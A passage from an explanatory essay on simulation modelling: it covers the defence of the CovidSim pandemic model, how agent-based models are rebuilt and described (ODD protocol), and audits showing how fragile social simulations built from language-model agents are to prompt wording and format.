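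He stands by Report 9's main conclusions. Projected deaths are proportional to the share of infected people who die, but he says mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even if that share had been 0.3% or lower, rather than about 1%. This is a good defence because it addresses the comparison the report was meant to inform, and an error of a factor of two or three doesn't change that comparison when demand exceeds hospital capacity many times over.

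The reply works less well for suppression, because testing a range of values gives little protection if the true value lies outside it. Ferguson's later estimates of the reproduction number were 2.8 to 3, above the highest value that Report 9 had tested. At that level, only the report's most intensive set of measures could be expected to make cases fall.

His other defence is that different models agreed. His team later got almost identical results for the UK with a simpler model, which tracks how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered instead of simulating each person. A group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine also got very similar results. The government's modelling advisers relied on such comparisons and nearly always asked at least three groups to work on the same question. The agreement is strong evidence that bugs in CovidSim did not produce the main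 result, because the other groups had written their own code.

However, agreement between models does not test an assumption they all share. Every model the advisers used before the summer of 2020 assumed that people who had recovered would not catch the virus again within the period studied, which turned out to be largely right. None of the models they used before the lockdown represented care homes, where many people later died.

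CovidSim also left out the possibility that frightened people would stay at home without being told to. Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley included this in a paper that the advisers discussed in March 2020. In his model, people's own caution could stretch the epidemic to as long as 18 months, and 400,000 to 1.7 million people would die, partly because he assumed that the disease would become four to five times as deadly once hospitals were full. Ferguson thought past epidemics did not support such a long delay. He later pointed to Bulgaria, where a wave killed 0.25% of the population in two months after the country had lifted most restrictions. He says his team left out voluntary changes in behaviour because nobody had a validated model of them. But leaving them out amounts to assuming that they have no effect, and Riley's paper shows that this assumption affected the predicted length of the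 epidemic.

Edeling and Crommelin say their results are not an argument against modelling. They credit CovidSim with showing the government that it would need several measures at once, and they want modellers to publish error bars when a model's results may guide important decisions. Nguyen (2024) argues that error bars aren't enough, because those from one model leave out the possibility that the model itself is wrong. He recommends that scientific advisers follow climate scientists in attaching their own judgement of confidence to each projection: "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say."

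The problem resurfaced when the Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on the government's decisions. The executive summary said modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The head of the UK's statistics regulator raised this in a letter (Humpherson 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). In a reply of the same title, the Inquiry's secretary, Connah, said "established" was too definitive and did not reflect the uncertainty in all modelling.

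## Can someone else rebuild the model and get the same result?

Eglen's check of CovidSim reran the Imperial team's own program. Rerunning a program shows that the published figures came from it, but it also repeats any mistake in the code. Writing a new program from the published description will usually reveal such a mistake, because a second programmer is unlikely to make the same one and the results will differ. Van de Rijt and colleagues found the error in Bruch and Mare's model of segregation this way.

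When the two versions disagree, the mistake may be in the original code or in the rebuild, or the description may leave out something that affects the result. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) lists six ways a rebuild can differ from the original, starting with the one least likely to change the result: time, hardware, programming language, toolkit, algorithms and authors.

### Three grades of agreement

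In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to make one model reproduce the results of another built for a different purpose. They knew of only one earlier attempt to show that two different models were equivalent.

Their target was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads between villages on a square grid. Each village has five cultural features, such as language or style of dress, and each feature starts with one of 15 values at random. The program repeatedly picks a village, one of its neighbours and one feature. If the two villages have the same value for that feature, the first village copies the neighbour on some other feature where they differ. Similar neighbours therefore grow more alike, while neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. A run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Axelrod's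 most surprising result was that as the grid gets larger, the number of distinct cultural regions left at the end first rises and then falls.

The other model was Sugarscape, by Epstein and Axtell, in which agents can move, eat, trade and fight. To align it with Axelrod's, they turned off movement, put an agent on every square and substituted his rule for copying culture. They worked from a draft of his article instead of his code, and had to meet him to settle points it left unclear.

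The researchers distinguish three grades of agreement:

- Numerical identity means that both models produce exactly the same numbers. This is too much to expect of models that involve chance.
- Distributional equivalence means that the spread of results over many runs is statistically indistinguishable.
- Relational equivalence means that both models show the same relationship between quantities, such as regions becoming more numerous and then less numerous as the grid grows.

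They aimed for distributional equivalence and ran each model 40 times on each of three grid sizes. For each number of regions, their test compares the share of each model's runs that ended with that many or fewer, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 40 runs per model, a gap above 0.304 is statistically significant. The gap was 0.225 on the 5 by 5 grid and 0.175 on the 10 by 10 grid, but 0.5 on the 20 by 20 grid, where Sugarscape averaged 9.2 regions and Axelrod's model 16.3. Both models still had fewer regions on the 20 by 20 grid than on the 10 by 10 grid, so they agreed on the direction of that change.

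The cause was the order in which agents acted. Sugarscape gave every agent one turn before anyone had another, while Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time. The researchers had noticed this but decided it was too small to matter. In 400 random picks from 400 villages, though, about 37% of villages get no turn and 26% get at least two. When Sugarscape also picked at random, its average rose to 14.8 and the difference between the two models' results was no longer significant.

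They also pointed out a flaw in their own test. Differences are harder to detect with fewer runs, so a researcher who wants two models to match has a reason to run them less. With only ten runs of each, a gap of 0.5 would not have been statistically significant. They suggested setting the largest acceptable difference in advance, then requiring the data to rule out anything larger.

The work took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell 37. Once the models matched, the researchers could also test Axelrod's assumption that villages stay in place by letting the agents move. In a population of 100, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1, so the lasting diversity in his model depends on that assumption.

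### What a mismatch can uncover

In *Replication, Replication and Replication* (2003), Edmonds and Hales rebuilt a model of cooperation that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had published in *Nature*. The model has 100 agents, each with a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent helps another if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. Helping lowers the agent's score by 0.1 and raises the other agent's by 1. The program fills each place in the next generation by comparing two agents' scores and copying the higher scorer. The *Nature* paper concluded that agents who help others with similar tags can establish cooperation, even if nobody returns favours.

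Edmonds and Hales wrote the program twice, independently. The two versions agreed with each other but not with the published figures. The table shows how often agents helped.

| Meetings per agent per generation | Published | Rebuilt, ties decided at random | Rebuilt, current agent wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 42.6% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

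The published description did not include a rule for when two agents have the same score. This matters most when no agents are helping, because then every score is zero and every comparison is a tie. If the current agent wins ties, each agent replaces itself and the tags stay different. If ties are broken at random, some agents leave several copies, and the copies have identical tags and help each other.

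A rebuild tested only at three meetings would have matched the original almost perfectly. The mismatch at two meetings led Edmonds and Hales to look more closely at why agents helped at all. When they required tags to differ by less than the tolerance, rather than by no more than the tolerance, helping disappeared. When they changed each tag very slightly at reproduction, helping at three meetings fell from 73.7% to 4.0%. Most of the cooperation had come from agents that were exact copies of each other and could not refuse to help under the original rule. This finding is much narrower than the one in *Nature*, although the published numbers were mostly reproducible.

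Wilensky and Rand had a similar surprise when rebuilding a model by Axelrod and Hammond, in which agents often evolve to cooperate only with their own group. In ten runs of each version, 79.7% of interactions were cooperative in Wilensky's first rebuild, compared with 74.2% in the original, and 69.1% of agents had the ethnocentric strategy, compared with 76.3%. The main conclusion held, but both differences were statistically significant. Rand suspected that the results differed because agents acted in turn in the original and simultaneously in the rebuild. Changing this in the rebuild didn't affect its results, and he and Wilensky then proved that it couldn't. They also found that a student comparing the models had misread some variable names and mistaken counts of agent types for counts of interactions, which shows that a rebuild must also reproduce the original's measurements.

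Sometimes a rebuilt model reproduces the original result, but the result turns out to be fragile. *Appearances can be deceiving* re-examines Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how social norms evolve and reports that longer runs, slightly different parameters or different arbitrary assumptions can give the opposite results.

### The ODD protocol

Most of these mismatches came from details that the modellers had not thought worth writing down. The ODD protocol is a template for describing an agent-based model in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. Ecologists led by Volker Grimm introduced it in 2006, and *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) is its second update. ODD stands for Overview (the first three of the protocol's seven elements), Design concepts (the fourth) and Details (the last three).

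| Element | What the modeller states | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question, and the observations that the model should reproduce | Choosing the test after seeing the results |
| Entities, state variables and scales | The kinds of agent, what can vary about them, and what a time step and a grid square represent | Taking a step for a month when it is a year |
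| Process overview and scheduling | Everything that happens in a step, and in what order | Mismatches like the one between Sugarscape and Axelrod's model |
| Design concepts | Answers on 11 topics, such as what agents know and where chance enters | Mistaking a result built into the rules for one that emerged |
| Initialization | The state of the model at the start | Scattering the first AI adopters at random when the original put them in one industry |
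| Input data | Outside data that the program reads as it runs, such as yearly AI prices | Running the model under different outside conditions |
| Submodels | The full rules, equations and parameter values | Gaps such as a missing rule for ties |

Under the official instructions, *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm, 2020), a modeller can identify the state variables by asking what she would need to save to stop the program and later restart it in exactly the same state. She must also say whether agents see each other's changes immediately or only after everyone has acted. The two versions of the adoption model, in which 24% and 45% of firms had AI after five years, differed in this choice.

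Grimm, Railsback and colleagues admit that many ODD descriptions are too incomplete to rebuild a model from. Modellers tend to write down their simplified mental picture of the model, so the paper's motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". It also recommends linking the text to the relevant parts of the code. Descriptions typically run to 5 or 10 pages, or more than 30 for complex models, and often end up in a supplement that reviewers may read less carefully. The template can't make a modeller describe a rule she doesn't know is there. For example, if she has never noticed that scores can tie, she will probably not mention ties unless she writes the description with the code in front of her.

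By 2019 the proportion of agent-based modelling papers that used the ODD protocol had grown significantly only in the life sciences. Researchers have since begun to give ODD descriptions to language models and have them write the code.

### Eighteen models rebuilt

*Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2009 test of how useful ODD was. Researchers from Grimm's department at a German environmental research centre, and some close collaborators, rebuilt 18 models from ecology, epidemiology, game theory and other fields. None of them had helped to develop the model they rebuilt. They rewrote its description in the ODD format, programmed the model in NetLogo, a free language for agent-based modelling, and tried to reproduce at least one main result. Most were experienced modellers, but they had little or no experience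 with ODD or NetLogo. Three were new to programming and had help from colleagues.

The paper reports 15 successes, but its list of models shows 14 full successes, two partial ones and two failures. *Replicating models with NetLogo and the ODD protocol*, a forum post announcing the study, also gives 14. Each rebuild took 2 to 12 working days. The paper gives a mean of five days, though the times it lists have a mean of six and a median of five. Testing and debugging usually took the longest.

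Eight of the original descriptions lacked key information, most often rules, equations or parameter values. In three cases the original authors had to help. Rebuilds succeeded for all ten models with complete descriptions, but for only four of the eight with gaps. This is good evidence that incomplete descriptions are a major reason rebuilds fail.

The study is weaker evidence for ODD itself, because nobody rebuilt the same models without it. A rebuild counted as a success if it qualitatively reproduced a main result, which is close to the lowest of the three grades of agreement. The researchers had also avoided very complex models. A NetLogo rebuild of Railsback and Harvey's trout model took about six months. In *Replicating complex agent based models, a formidable task* (2017), Donkin, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt a fairly complex model in NetLogo and could not reproduce the original results.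 They then rebuilt it in Repast, another toolkit, and got different results again.

### When the agents are language models

ODD's submodels element assumes that agents follow rules that someone can write out. When the agents are language models, the program assembles a prompt from instructions, a description of the person, and part of the agent's history. Code called a parser then extracts an action from the model's text reply. If the parser can't find a valid action, the program may prompt the model again or choose an action at random. All of these steps can affect behaviour, but ODD has no set place to describe them.

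*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes adding five blocks to the template. They cover how the agents remember and act, how the prompt describes their identities, the model and its settings, how each call to the model works, and how the researchers checked the results. The block on calls has to include the exact prompt, the rule for trimming the agent's history, the parser, and how often parsing failed.

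They reviewed 28 published simulations, checking whether an independent programmer could determine each item of this information from the paper and its linked files or would have to guess. Of the 306 item scores for how prompts were built and replies parsed, 236 (77%) fell short of fully determined, including those for items that a paper described only in part. The figure was 62% for building prompts and 96% for handling replies. No paper fully specified its main call to the model. Of the 27 papers scored on what the program did after a failed reply, 23 gave no information about it. The nine papers that drew conclusions about policy specified their main calls less completely, on average, than the 11 that made claims about mechanisms. One person did all the scoring with a new scheme, so 77% is a rough figure.

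None of the 28 papers recorded the identifier that shows exactly which build of a model produced the replies. Some providers don't disclose it, so the omission isn't always the researchers' fault. Providers can also change a model without notice, so even rerunning the original code may not give the original result.

Downes and colleagues used a multiverse analysis to find out whether such details matter. In this method, researchers list the choices that a careful reader might make differently, run the study under the alternatives, and see how much the results vary. They applied it to a naming game that Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published in 2025, which other researchers interpret differently. In the rebuilt version, 24 language-model agents meet in pairs and each picks one of two letters, M or Q. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers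 its last five meetings, and the group usually settles on one letter.

The researchers built a baseline version and seven alternatives, each with a single change, and ran each version 20 times.

| Version | Runs that settled on M, out of 20 | Rounds until 95% of meetings matched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 16.1 |
| Memory written as a story instead of a table | 9 | 15.6 |
| Memory written as structured data (JSON) | 6 | 17.6 |
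| Oldest meetings listed first | 9 | 19.9 |
| Score counted over the whole game | 7 | 14.9 |
| All agents paired off in each round | 11 | 19.4 |
| Random letter if the reply is unreadable | 7 | 15.3 |
| Model told that it is a player | 20 | 5.3 |

The prompt in the original study asks the model to act as an outside observer and predict what a player will do. The paper states this instruction, but someone rebuilding the game could easily miss it and tell the model that it is the player. That one change raised the share of runs settling on M from 0.35 to 1.00 and made agreement three times faster.

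The study can't show that the other choices are harmless. With 20 runs per version, a version would have had to settle on M in about 15 runs to differ significantly from the baseline's 7. The researchers would have needed about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. They also changed only one choice at a time, so they could not detect interactions between choices. Testing every combination would require 64 versions, even with only two options for each of the six choices.

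They also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different language model from the original study's, and a different setting for how random its replies are. The original setting was in the supplement, which they give as another example of how easily readers miss such details. Their result therefore shows that the rebuilt game is sensitive to the instruction, but the original might not be.

The study also doesn't explain why the instruction matters. The researchers tested the model outside the game by giving it made-up memories of two failed meetings. In the baseline version, the model leaned towards M, but most games ended on Q. When told it was a player, it leaned towards Q, but all 20 games ended on M. Chance could explain the baseline result but is very unlikely to explain the second.

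Nobody has yet shown that ODD+LLM makes simulations easier to rebuild. Downes and colleagues propose to test this by giving readers completed descriptions and asking them to reconstruct the calls.

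## What changes when the simulated people are language models?

In the naming game, one sentence of the prompt decided which letter the agents settled on. When agents follow written rules, a modeller can read the rules to find out why a result is strange. Language-model agents have no such rules, but the modeller also doesn't have to invent their behaviour.

### How such an agent works

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) built agents simple enough to describe in full. Two of them play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but two players who cooperate throughout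 finish with 30 points each, compared with 10 each if both always defect.

Each agent's prompt consists of a persona, the rules of the game and a record of the earlier rounds, and the model replies with an action and a short reason. If the program can't find a valid action in the reply, it asks once more, and if that also fails, it counts the agent as having defected. The language model keeps nothing between rounds, so an agent's memory is whatever text the program puts into the next prompt.

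Larger simulations have more parts. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. The program stores each inhabitant's experiences and retrieves some of them for each new prompt. It also prompts the model to summarise the memories and plan ahead. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2026), Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues find the same few modules (memory, reflection, planning and communication) in simulations of very different sizes, including one with more than 10,000 agents.

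Language models appeal to modellers because they remove the need to write down how people behave. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, explain that social scientists long distrusted agent-based models partly because the agents followed such simple rules, and because modellers often chose rules that merely seemed sensible to them. Without a language model, someone simulating an office whose employer introduces AI would have to write rules for who learns the new tool, who avoids it and who looks for another job, with few data on any of these. A language model will generate an answer for any employee and situation the modeller describes, and it was trained on a vast amount of text in which people explain such decisions.

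The drawback is that the modeller has no parameter to adjust for, say, how much an employee fears losing her job, and can only reword the prompt and see what happens.

### How well a model can stand in for one person

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the approach but list five challenges: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy (answers that please the user), alienness (superficially accurate results produced in an unhuman way) and poor generalization to new situations. They think all five are tractable. For now, they support cautious use in exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one.

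The best evidence in their favor comes from simulations of real, named individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave a language model one person's transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The paper's first version became known for a figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains is a ratio. The simulations matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70%.

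Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and these are its scores on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study:

| Method | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
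| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview helps a great deal, and the table also gives baselines for judging the headline result. In these data, predicting the same answer for everyone is about 75% as accurate as people's own second attempt. Demographic personas, which most simulations use, add almost nothing to that. A standard statistical method that had other people's answers to the same question reached 72.6% without a language model. The language model's advantage is that it does equally well on questions nobody has been asked yet.

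But survey answers are opinions, and a simulation of jobs or markets has to predict behaviour. Participants also played five economic games for real money, and giving the model their interviews didn't improve its predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices differed from the real ones by 0.27 on average when the model was given demographics, and by 0.29 when it was given interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choice that earns the most, whatever the researchers told the model about the person.

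The participants also took part in five psychological experiments. The simulations ranked the five effects almost correctly but exaggerated their size, by a median factor of 8.2 when based on demographics and 4.9 when based on interviews and surveys. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who used the better simulations to plan a study would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the participants she needed.

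A November 2026 test finds a smaller advantage over simple methods. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and predicts how groups of Europeans answer surveys. Its error is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the prediction to be exact. On held-back questions from survey families it had trained on, the system's error was 4.5%, against 5.1% for a statistical model that uses demographics and 5.6% for giving every group the national figures. On new questions its error was 4.7%, and prompted versions of Claude did better, at 3.3% and 3.7%.

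None of these tests involves agents that affect each other, yet agent-based models are built to study those interactions. An agent that answers questions well on its own may still behave unrealistically over many rounds of interaction.

### What reviewers found in the published simulations

Larooij and Törnberg searched for simulations in which several language-model agents interact and stand for human beings, and found 35 papers by March 2025. In 22 of them, the only main check was subjective, such as the researchers' own view that the results looked realistic, and 15 of those 22 relied entirely on subjective checks. In some papers, researchers had a language model judge how human another language model seemed.

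Researchers build simulated social networks mainly to learn how a platform's design affects its users, but papers that compared their simulations with data tended to check whether the agents' posts read like real posts. The relevant test is whether agents respond to each other and to the platform at the same times and in the same ways as real users.

None of the 35 papers included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, and most used a single run. One reason is the number of language model replies required. In a simulation with 100 agents and 15 rounds, where 30% of agents act in each round, one run needs about 450 replies. The Sobol design for 50 parameters takes 52,000 runs, which would need over 23 million replies.

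People trust some agent-based models because they are carefully calibrated to a real case, and others, such as Schelling's, because they are so simple that anyone can see why the result follows. Larooij and Törnberg's deeper objection is that language-model agents are hard to calibrate and also too complicated to serve as a clear thought experiment. They do think these agents offer one new possibility, studying how stories and shared meanings shape a society, since rule-following agents can't tell each other stories.

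A larger audit has since found similar problems. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025, revised September 2026) checked 576 simulations from 350 papers against six conditions. The agents should differ from one another (profile), really interact (interaction), keep a lasting memory (memory), act without instructions that dictate the result (minimal control) and be unable to tell what the experiment is about (unawareness). The researchers should also compare the outcome with data on people, not only with a theory (realism). Most simulations met the first three conditions, but only 47% met minimal control, 38% unawareness and 36% realism. Fourteen of the 576 met all six.

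The audit's estimate of the share of simulations whose instructions steered the agents is uncertain. Six language models made the judgments, and they agreed only moderately with human judges. The models also tended to count a personality description as steering when human experts did not, so the true share may be lower.

The re-runs are more informative. Zhou and colleagues took five published simulations whose code was available and changed the features that broke their principles.

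| Simulation | Original design | Changed design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Prompt tells agents to favour news that fits their beliefs | No such instruction | Believers fall from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Prompt lists who likes whom | Agents infer this from conversation | "Balanced" groups of three fall from 61% to 34% |
| Telephone game | Prompt asks agents to pass the message on accurately | No such instruction | The meaning drifts faster |
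| Following the crowd | Prompt states how many others chose each answer | Agents hear the others in a discussion | Agents follow the majority less |
| Growth of a friendship network | Prompt states how many friends each person has | Agents talk to each other first | A few agents still gather most of the friends |

Four of the five results weakened or reversed, and the fifth held up. The fake-news case is the clearest example, because the original prompt included an instruction to produce the bias that then seemed to emerge from the simulation.

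In the second case, a group of three counts as balanced if all three are friends, if all three are enemies, or if exactly one pair are friends. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a balanced group 62.5% of the time, so the original 61% is little evidence of any pull towards balance. In the changed version, agents often befriended two people who disliked each other and kept both friendships, which counts as unbalanced under the theory.

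Zhou and colleagues chose these five papers because each broke one of the principles, so the four-out-of-five result is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The re-runs show that the published results depended on the design, but they include no comparison with people doing the same tasks, so it is unclear whether the new designs come any closer to human behaviour.

### The same persona in prose and in bullet points

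Ye and colleagues made a much smaller change, varying only the format of the persona. The persona describes a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent, adapts, and stays competitive. They wrote it as two sentences of prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table, and ran each version 30 times.

With GPT-5.2 as both players, the prose persona led to almost constant cooperation and the bulleted list to mostly defection, a difference of 76 percentage points in cooperation rates. The team's October 2026 follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the rates as 98.2% and 23.0%. A researcher's conclusion about whether these agents learn to cooperate would therefore depend on which format they used for the persona.

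The lists and the prose are worded differently. In the list, "Stay strategic and competitive" has its own line, while the prose only mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence. But the table has that line too, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as often with the table as with the prose, so the extra emphasis can't explain the gap by itself.

The effect depends heavily on the model. The table below gives the difference in cooperation between prose and a bulleted list, in percentage points. The last column shows the average difference in the follow-up when one agent played against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move.

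| Language model | Two agents, May 2026 | Two agents, follow-up | One agent against fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 75 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 | 78 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 | 36 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 | 1 | 10 |

For three of the models, the difference was much larger when they played against a copy of themselves. A likely reason is that each defection goes into the record that both agents receive in the next round, which makes another defection more probable. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was smaller. It was also smaller for GPT-5.2 when the team compared prose with the table, averaging 59 points against the fixed strategies but only 1 point between two agents. Testing agents one at a time can therefore miss a sensitivity or find one that disappears when the agents interact.

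The team also varied how the record of earlier rounds appeared, as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Most of these changes moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by less than 10 points. But describing the game in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised its cooperation by 19 points in the follow-up. It would have been hard to predict which of these details would matter, or for which model.

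### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Ye and colleagues separate changes to the simulated society from changes to how the program describes the same society to the model. A result can reasonably depend on the society. If people with similar opinions are more closely connected, an echo chamber should be more likely to form, and a simulation that didn't respond would be suspect. This kind of sensitivity limits where a claim holds. But if the result depends on whether the persona is written as a list or a paragraph, the researcher has learned something about the program rather than about society, which undermines the claim.

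Their second simulation has 100 agents on a social network, each with a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. Over 15 rounds, agents see their neighbours' posts and can post, repost, reply or do nothing. The simulation's score is 0 when agents interact without regard to opinion and 1 when they interact only with their own side. In the May study, moving from a network with few links between like-minded agents to one with more raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.14 to 0.29, as expected. In the follow-up, rewriting the personas from bullet points into prose lowered the score by 0.19, a larger effect than that of the network links the simulation was meant to study. Across the two persona versions, agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but the same person to respond to only 55% of the time.

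The two studies also disagree. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised the score by 0.03, and making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, with the same settings, the number of posts changed the score by 0.001 and activity changed it by 0.07. Chance or something else in the set-up must account for the reversal. The team used different statistical tests in the two studies, but the choice of test doesn't change the size of a measured effect. Someone who relied on the May study alone would have worried about the number of posts, when activity had the larger effect in the follow-up.

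It isn't always obvious which group a change belongs in. Ye and colleagues class the number of posts in the feed as a detail that should not affect a claim about echo chambers, but a regulator deciding whether platforms should shorten their feeds would need to know the effect of that number. A modeller has to sort the changes again for each claim before seeing the results, and Ye and colleagues recommend writing the list down in advance. They also argue that a claim about policy needs wider checks than an exploratory one.

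### Results that the model has already read

A language model's training text includes textbooks, research papers and news. If a simulation repeats a famous experiment, the agents may reproduce the published result because it was in that text, even if the simulated conditions would not lead real people to it. In older agent-based models, this could happen only if the modeller wrote the result into the rules.

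Zhou and colleagues gave six recent language models the instructions from the simulations in their audit and asked what the researchers were studying. The models were right 65% of the time, and 84% of the time for classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Older models were right 51% of the time, but on a smaller set of 39 papers, so the comparison is rough. A model's ability to name an experiment when asked doesn't prove that this knowledge affects its behaviour during the experiment. The friends-and-enemies simulation is better evidence that it does. In the original version, agents often cited the theory by name in their written reasoning, and hiding the cues that revealed the theory lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points.

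The best-known dispute on this point concerns the naming game. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024 preprint) describes the classic version, in which a speaker offers a word to a listener. If the listener already knows the word, both players forget all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to their list. After many rounds between random pairs, the whole population settles on one word without any leader. In the preprint, language-model agents settled on one letter from a small set in the same way.

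Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg replied that such behaviour is observationally equivalent to data leakage, meaning that agents that develop a convention would look the same as agents that reproduce what the model has read about conventions. This is another case of equifinality. They also objected that when the rules discard every word except the successful one, it is trivial that the model keeps using it.

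Flint Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They wrote that the rule about discarding words is a standard part of the game, and that they had set out to study how populations of language models behave in a familiar setting, not to show that conventions arise under any conditions. They also pointed to two findings beyond agreement on a word. Populations favoured some letters over others even when individual agents showed no preference, and small groups of committed agents could overturn an established convention.

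The preference for certain letters is the stronger evidence against recall, since no published account of the naming game would lead a model to prefer M to Q. The effect of committed minorities is weaker evidence, because it matches earlier theory and experiments with people, and recall would produce the same match. Recall is mainly a problem when a researcher treats the agents as evidence about people. It matters less if the claim is only about how AI agents coordinate with each other, because the claim can hold wherever they learned the behavior.

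*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), a later study, suggests a way to make such agents easier to examine. It replaced four language models with tables that give the probability of choosing each word for each possible memory, and the tables closely reproduced the models' choices. With two words and five remembered meetings, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories, so a modeller can read the table like any other rule and run it thousands of times with little computation. This works only because the game is so small; no one could list every possible memory of a simulated office worker.

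Recall also undermines held-out tests. A modeller who fits a rule-based model to AI adoption data up to 2024 can fairly test it on 2025 data. But if a language model's training text runs to 2026, its agents may recall what happened in 2025, so a good match is weak evidence that the simulation can predict adoption. Only events after the training text ends can serve as held-out data.

### Too little variety

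Simulated people tend to resemble each other more than real people do. In the study by Park and colleagues, answers from simulations with demographic personas had a standard deviation 70% as large as the participants'. Using interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation in behaviour found less of it than in human populations. Taillandier and colleagues call this tendency a drift towards an average persona, and warn that starting with varied personas doesn't guarantee varied behaviour later.

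In an agent-based model, this can distort the result even if the average agent is exactly right, because change often begins with unusual people. Take the price model of AI adoption, in which each firm buys AI once the price falls below its own break-even price. Suppose the simulated firms have the correct median but vary only 70% as much (on a logarithmic scale). The adoption curve then changes as follows:

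| Years | Real variety | 70% of real variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 40% | 36% |
| 8 | 85% | 92% |

The simulation includes almost none of the early adopters or the firms that hold out longest. It understates adoption by half in year three and overstates it in year eight. These errors would most mislead someone studying the workers who are hit first or the firms left behind. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that simulations with too little variety can neglect marginalised groups or replace them with stereotypes.

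Better data about individuals reduce the problem. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers, which closed most of the gap on their measures of distortion in surveys. In the economic games, however, the trained model gave nearly everyone the same answer. GPT-4o, an older model, had shown little loss of variety with demographic personas, so a newer model isn't necessarily more suitable.

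### Judging by eye

Smallville's designers tested their agents by interviewing them about their memories and plans, and about how they would react if, for example, their breakfast were burning. One hundred people then compared answers from different versions of an agent with answers a person had written in that agent's role. This was a reasonable test of believable behaviour, which was the study's aim. Others have since used the same kind of test to support claims about society.

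Fluent text makes people poor judges of whether a simulation is realistic. Taillandier and colleagues call this mistake the Fluency Fallacy and cite an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a program and had to say which was the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. If a program can seem more human than a person does, asking whether a simulation seems human can't reveal its errors.

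Measuring simulated posts against real ones reveals differences that readers miss. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, had a small language model imitate politicians and ordinary users on the social network X, then compared its posts with what these people had actually written. When prompted only with a description or examples, the model wrote English posts that were 63% longer than the originals. After training on real posts, it matched their length almost exactly, and its word-overlap score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Training helped less in German. Münker and colleagues want researchers to publish such error measurements next to any finding from a simulated network, so that readers can judge how much weight to give it.

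Even this checks only the text. A simulation could copy every user's style and still be wrong about which posts spread.

### MiroFish

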